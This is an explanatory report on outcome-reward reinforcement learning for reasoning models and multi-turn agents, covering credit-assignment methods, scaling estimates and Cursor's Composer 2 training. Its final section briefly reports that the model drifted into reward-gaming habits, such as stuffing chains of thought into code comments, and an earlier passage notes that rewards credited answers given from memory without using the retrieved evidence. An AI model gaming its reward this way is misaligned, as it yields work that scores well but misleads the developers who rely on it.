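Since mid-2026, AI systems have solved many problems that mathematicians could not. By the start of August, OpenAI had published new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by an internal version of its model Astra. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade.

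The systems behind these results can find ideas that nobody had published. If their training relied heavily on outcome reward, as is usual for reasoning models, then such training doesn't confine a model to known solutions. But the labs haven't described their training in enough detail to separate the effect of outcome reward from the effects of better pretraining, models trained to grade proofs, or large-scale search.

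The number of attempts is also unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, which Willison reads as the cost per problem. Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. A proof checker can pick out one correct proof from thousands of failures, so an original proof may show what a model can do in many attempts rather than what it does reliably.

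The proofs also don't show whether training discarded other ideas, since a model that solves a famous problem may have lost the method needed for another. To find out, a laboratory would have to give the same open problems to the versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, allow each the same number of attempts and enough tokens to finish, and publish the failures as well as the proofs.

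## What happens when tasks get longer

Most of the experiments so far used problems that a model solves in one continuous piece of writing. An agent instead works in turns, writing a command, reading the computer's output and deciding what to do next. A single reward at the end has to cover all of these turns. Zhang gives typical sizes.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School-level word problem | 1 | 200–800 |
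| Hard competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household or online shop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Finding things on websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, nearly six times as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1 used on hard competition problems. If the noise grows with length and the useful signal does not, the trainer needs nearly six times as many rollouts for the same precision. Each rollout also takes nearly six times as much compute, so the total compute rises about 32-fold. The real increase is probably smaller, because the agents' token count includes text that their tools return. The optimiser does not train on that text, so it adds compute but little noise.

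### Tools, hidden information and unequal steps

Restarting from the middle of a rollout is also harder with an agent. By turn 30, it may have deleted files, sent a message or used up its allowance of requests to a website, and feeding the earlier text back into the model doesn't undo any of this. Software can save and restore some environments, such as a sealed-off copy of a codebase, but not someone else's website, and each reset can take seconds to minutes.

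An agent also sees only part of its situation. For example, it knows a database only through the results of its queries. A failure may therefore mean that the agent chose badly, or that it lacked a fact it had no way to discover. A turn that achieved nothing may still have been a sensible attempt to find something out. The final reward does not distinguish these cases, and Zhang notes that most credit-assignment methods don't either.

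An agent's turns also vary more in importance than the lines of a proof do. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin the attempt, while an awkwardly formatted report hardly matters. Only a few turns may decide the outcome, and often nobody can tell which ones until the work is finished. It is also harder to judge each step as it happens. The value of a search query, for example, depends on what the search returns.

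### What a restored state can show

Zhang states two results about what anyone can learn about a single step. In the first, a trainer restores the exact situation before the step and runs both the agent's step and an alternative. Both runs must then continue with the same policy, checker and length limit. The average difference in reward over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the step's causal effect. The effect is always relative to the chosen alternative, so a search that looks valuable compared with doing nothing can look worthless compared with a better search.

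Without a restored state, the text of past rollouts may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. The proof uses a coin flip. For example, an agent might either restart a server or leave it alone, with a hidden coin determining the server's condition. Because of something missing from the log, the agent always restarts the server when the coin lands heads and never when it lands tails, and every rollout succeeds. The table shows two worlds that would produce this log.

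| Coin | What the agent did | Result | The other choice, in world 1 | The other choice, in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Restarted | Success | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
| Tails | Left it alone | Success | Would have succeeded | Would have failed |

In world 1, restarting always works and leaving the server alone works half the time, so restarting raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In world 2, restarting works half the time and leaving the server alone always works, so restarting lowers the chance by 50 points. Both worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more of them would not help tell the two apart. This is a problem for any method that infers credit from the log alone, including a language model that reads the log and decides which turns mattered.

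This is less of a problem for ordinary outcome reward. During training, the software samples the model's choice given the text so far, so the agent would sometimes restart the server after tails and sometimes leave it alone after heads. Restarting would then succeed in 100% of rollouts in world 1 and 50% in world 2, so the rewards would differ between the two worlds. The plain policy gradient therefore remains unbiased when the environment hides information, but it still needs many rollouts on long tasks.

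### Restarts around a decisive moment

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, September 2026) describes ProVer, a method that uses restored states. It applies to tasks where some but fewer than half of the rollouts in a group succeed. A separate language model, GPT-5.4 mini, reads one successful rollout and searches the failed ones for the places where they got stuck. It then proposes a stretch of up to four turns that may have made the difference between success and failure.

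The software restores the environment just before and just after the stretch the judge proposed, and the policy attempts to finish the task eight times from each point. If two of eight attempts succeed from before the stretch and six of eight from after it, every token the policy wrote in the stretch gets a bonus of 0.5 on top of its GRPO advantage. If the success rate doesn't rise, the advantages stay the same. A bad proposal wastes 16 continuations, but the judge's output is never used as the reward, so the policy has little to gain from misleading the judge.

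The table gives average scores on ALFWorld (a simulated household), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and a set of questions that require searching.

| Training method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many rollouts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| ProVer with a randomly chosen stretch | not tested | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Neither extra rollouts nor restarts at random places improved on GRPO, so the gain depends on choosing a good place to restart. This agrees with Samanta and colleagues' restart experiments in pure reasoning. The judge doesn't have to be especially strong. Using the full-sized GPT-5.4 as the judge led to an average of 62.4%, lower than with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, ProVer generated 2% to 17% more tokens per training step than GRPO, depending on the task. Each step took 10% longer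 in the household simulator and 62% longer on the search questions.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Jung and colleagues repeated the evaluations but not the training. Their error bars therefore leave out variation between training runs, which may be several points. With the smaller model, the extra rollouts lowered GRPO's score on the shopping task by 3.5 points and raised it on the search questions by 2.2.

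ProVer's bonus also has a small bias because the method ignores negative estimates. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time both before and after a useless stretch, chance produces a positive estimate about 39% of the time, and the stretch gets a bonus of about 0.09 on average.

### Scoring searches by what they found

Another method needs no restarts. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions using up to three searches. After each search, a frozen copy of the policy is given only the question and the documents found so far, and the score is the probability it assigns to the known right answer. The copy isn't given the agent's reasoning or queries, so the agent can't raise the score by hinting at an answer in them.

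If $\Phi(D_k)$ is the average log-probability per token of the right answer given the documents found after $k$ searches, the basic credit for search $k$ is

$$U_k = \frac{\Phi(D_3) - \Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

The 6 only sets the scale. In the paper's example, $\Phi$ starts at −8, rises to −4 after a useful first search, falls to −7 after a misleading second one, and stays there when the third finds nothing new. The three searches get credits of +1/6, −1/2 and 0. The trainer compares these with the credits from other rollouts on the same question and uses the result to adjust the advantage of each search, and of the reasoning just before it, by at most 0.2. A search that finds no new documents can't get a positive adjustment.

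This credit exists even when every answer in a group is wrong, which happened for about 40% of questions when training the 3-billion-parameter model. The method produced some training signal in 97.8% of those groups. But the signal is not necessarily useful, since a version that adjusted only the search query, and not the reasoning before it, nearly always produced one and still scored below GRPO.

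On seven sets of questions, the full method raised average accuracy from 37.2% with GRPO to 38.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 37.8% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The 4.8-point gain for the larger model probably overstates the benefit of finer credit. GRPO scored only 0.6 points higher with the larger model than with the smaller one, so its run with the larger model may have gone badly. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the others in its group and, like GRPO, gives all the tokens in a rollout the same credit, reached 40.6% with the larger model, 2 points below the full method.

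Before training, the smaller model repeated a search query in 24% of its attempts. This rose to 42% with GRPO and 54% with RLOO, but stayed at 25% with the new method. Zhang describes a similar "echo trap" in earlier experiments, where agents trained on a single final reward kept making the same tool call. Random drift is unlikely to explain the increase, because repetition rose under both GRPO and RLOO, which assign credit uniformly. All the trained agents learned to use all three searches they were allowed, and the final reward did little to distinguish a useful third search from a wasted one. However, the larger model rarely repeated queries under any method, so repetition doesn't explain the bigger margin there.

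*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) extends this line of work to a 30-billion-parameter model. In its tests, outcome reward raised accuracy on all seven sets of questions, but on one set the share of correct answers supported by the retrieved documents fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. This is partly because the checker gives an answer from memory the same reward as a researched one. The proposed method gives less credit to correct answers that bypass available evidence. When a search finds evidence for the right answer but the model still answers wrongly, the method penalizes the answer more than the search. Compared with ordinary outcome reward, it raised average accuracy by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.3 points for the 30-billion-parameter one. Some of that gain may come from changing what training rewards, rather than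 from dividing the same reward more precisely.

### Short tests and unequal budgets

No agent in these experiments worked for hours. By Jung and colleagues' token counts, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO wrote about 1,850 tokens per rollout in the household simulator and about 300 on the search questions. Wang and colleagues' larger agent wrote fewer than 100 tokens per question. These agents take several turns but write less than a reasoning model on one hard mathematics problem. According to Zhang, researchers have mostly tested credit-assignment methods on tasks of 5 to 30 turns.

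Comparisons are also often uneven. Zhang audited 42 papers that propose such methods. Nearly all compared their method with a simpler one, but only 19 kept the model, data and budget fully equal. Another 21 did so in part, and the requirement didn't apply to the other two. Ten papers repeated their training runs to measure how much results varied by chance, while 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. A method that samples hundreds of continuations can easily beat a baseline given less compute, so many published margins are hard to interpret. ProVer's comparison with a larger GRPO budget handles this better than most.

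It is still unclear whether a fixed budget is better spent on more rollouts or on finer credit. Zhang found no systematic answer, but expects finer credit to become the better choice as tasks get longer. Wei and colleagues' comparison of critics with GRPO, which lacks this finer credit, gives that expectation some support. GRPO could still catch up with critics on long terminal tasks, but it needed much larger batches to do so than on mathematics problems.

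### How far more training goes

Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (October 2025) uses charts from OpenAI to compare two ways of raising a reasoning model's score on AIME. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart covering OpenAI's o1 and o3 models fits this estimate, as scores rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much training.

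Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each early GPT generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates had equated that jump with about 1,000 times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so matching the jump would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

The first gains were cheap only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total cost of training. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord believed that leading developers were close to that point and had only one cheap tenfold increase left.

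Ord's estimate relies on a few charts from one company, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original o1 charts. His explanation, that progress is slow because each reward carries so few bits, was also incomplete. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining at every stage, its curve would start further along the compute axis and then rise just as steeply. The curve is flatter only if efficiency falls as training goes on. Readers of the essay raised this objection, and Ord accepted it.

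Reinforcement learning can become less efficient as rollouts get longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew at a roughly steady rate from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over its first 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores also rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, they rise half as steeply against the logarithm of compute as they would with fixed-length rollouts. A gain that takes 100 times as much pretraining would then take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This accounts for much of Ord's estimate, but not for the full factor of a million. A trainer could avoid the loss by keeping rollouts short, except on tasks that need long ones.

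Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the growth directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They found that pass rates followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

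For Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, $B$ was about 2. By their formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain then takes four times as much compute, whereas Ord's figure for going from 20% to 80% accuracy is 10,000 times. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Khatri and colleagues tracked single runs towards a ceiling of about 61% on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Ord compared scores on a separate test, partly across different models. A run can improve quickly and then level off, after which further gains depend on raising the ceiling.

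Changes other than adding compute can also improve performance. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling of one early recipe from 52% to 61%. A larger model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling.

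Khatri and colleagues left the study of multi-turn agents to future research. A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested similar curves on other models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) and found that how well the curves predicted results depended on the training data and the type of task. A smooth curve from training on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how training will scale for software agents.

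### Outcome reward over hundreds of tool calls

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence from longer tasks. Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, build on the same open model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Composer 2's longest tasks can take hundreds of tool calls. When a rollout exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary, sometimes several times in one task.

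The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, which receive no separate grade. A summary that omits an important fact makes failure more likely, so over many rollouts training discourages such omissions. Cursor found that these summaries led to fewer errors than summaries from a separate prompt and used far fewer tokens. Outcome reward can evidently teach a skill whose benefit appears only many turns later. Performance on held-out tasks also rose throughout training, both on average and for the best of several attempts, without the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed in mathematics.

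Besides outcomes, Cursor rewarded coding style and communication, and penalised poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also penalised effort, counting each extra step more heavily in a short task than in a long one. During training, the model began to put long chains of thought into code comments or to use only the terminal, and the developers added more rewards for behaviour as such problems appeared. The report does not compare this training with a version that divides credit among the turns. Two months later, for Composer 2.5, Cursor added its hints at the point of individual mistakes and kept the reward over the whole rollout.
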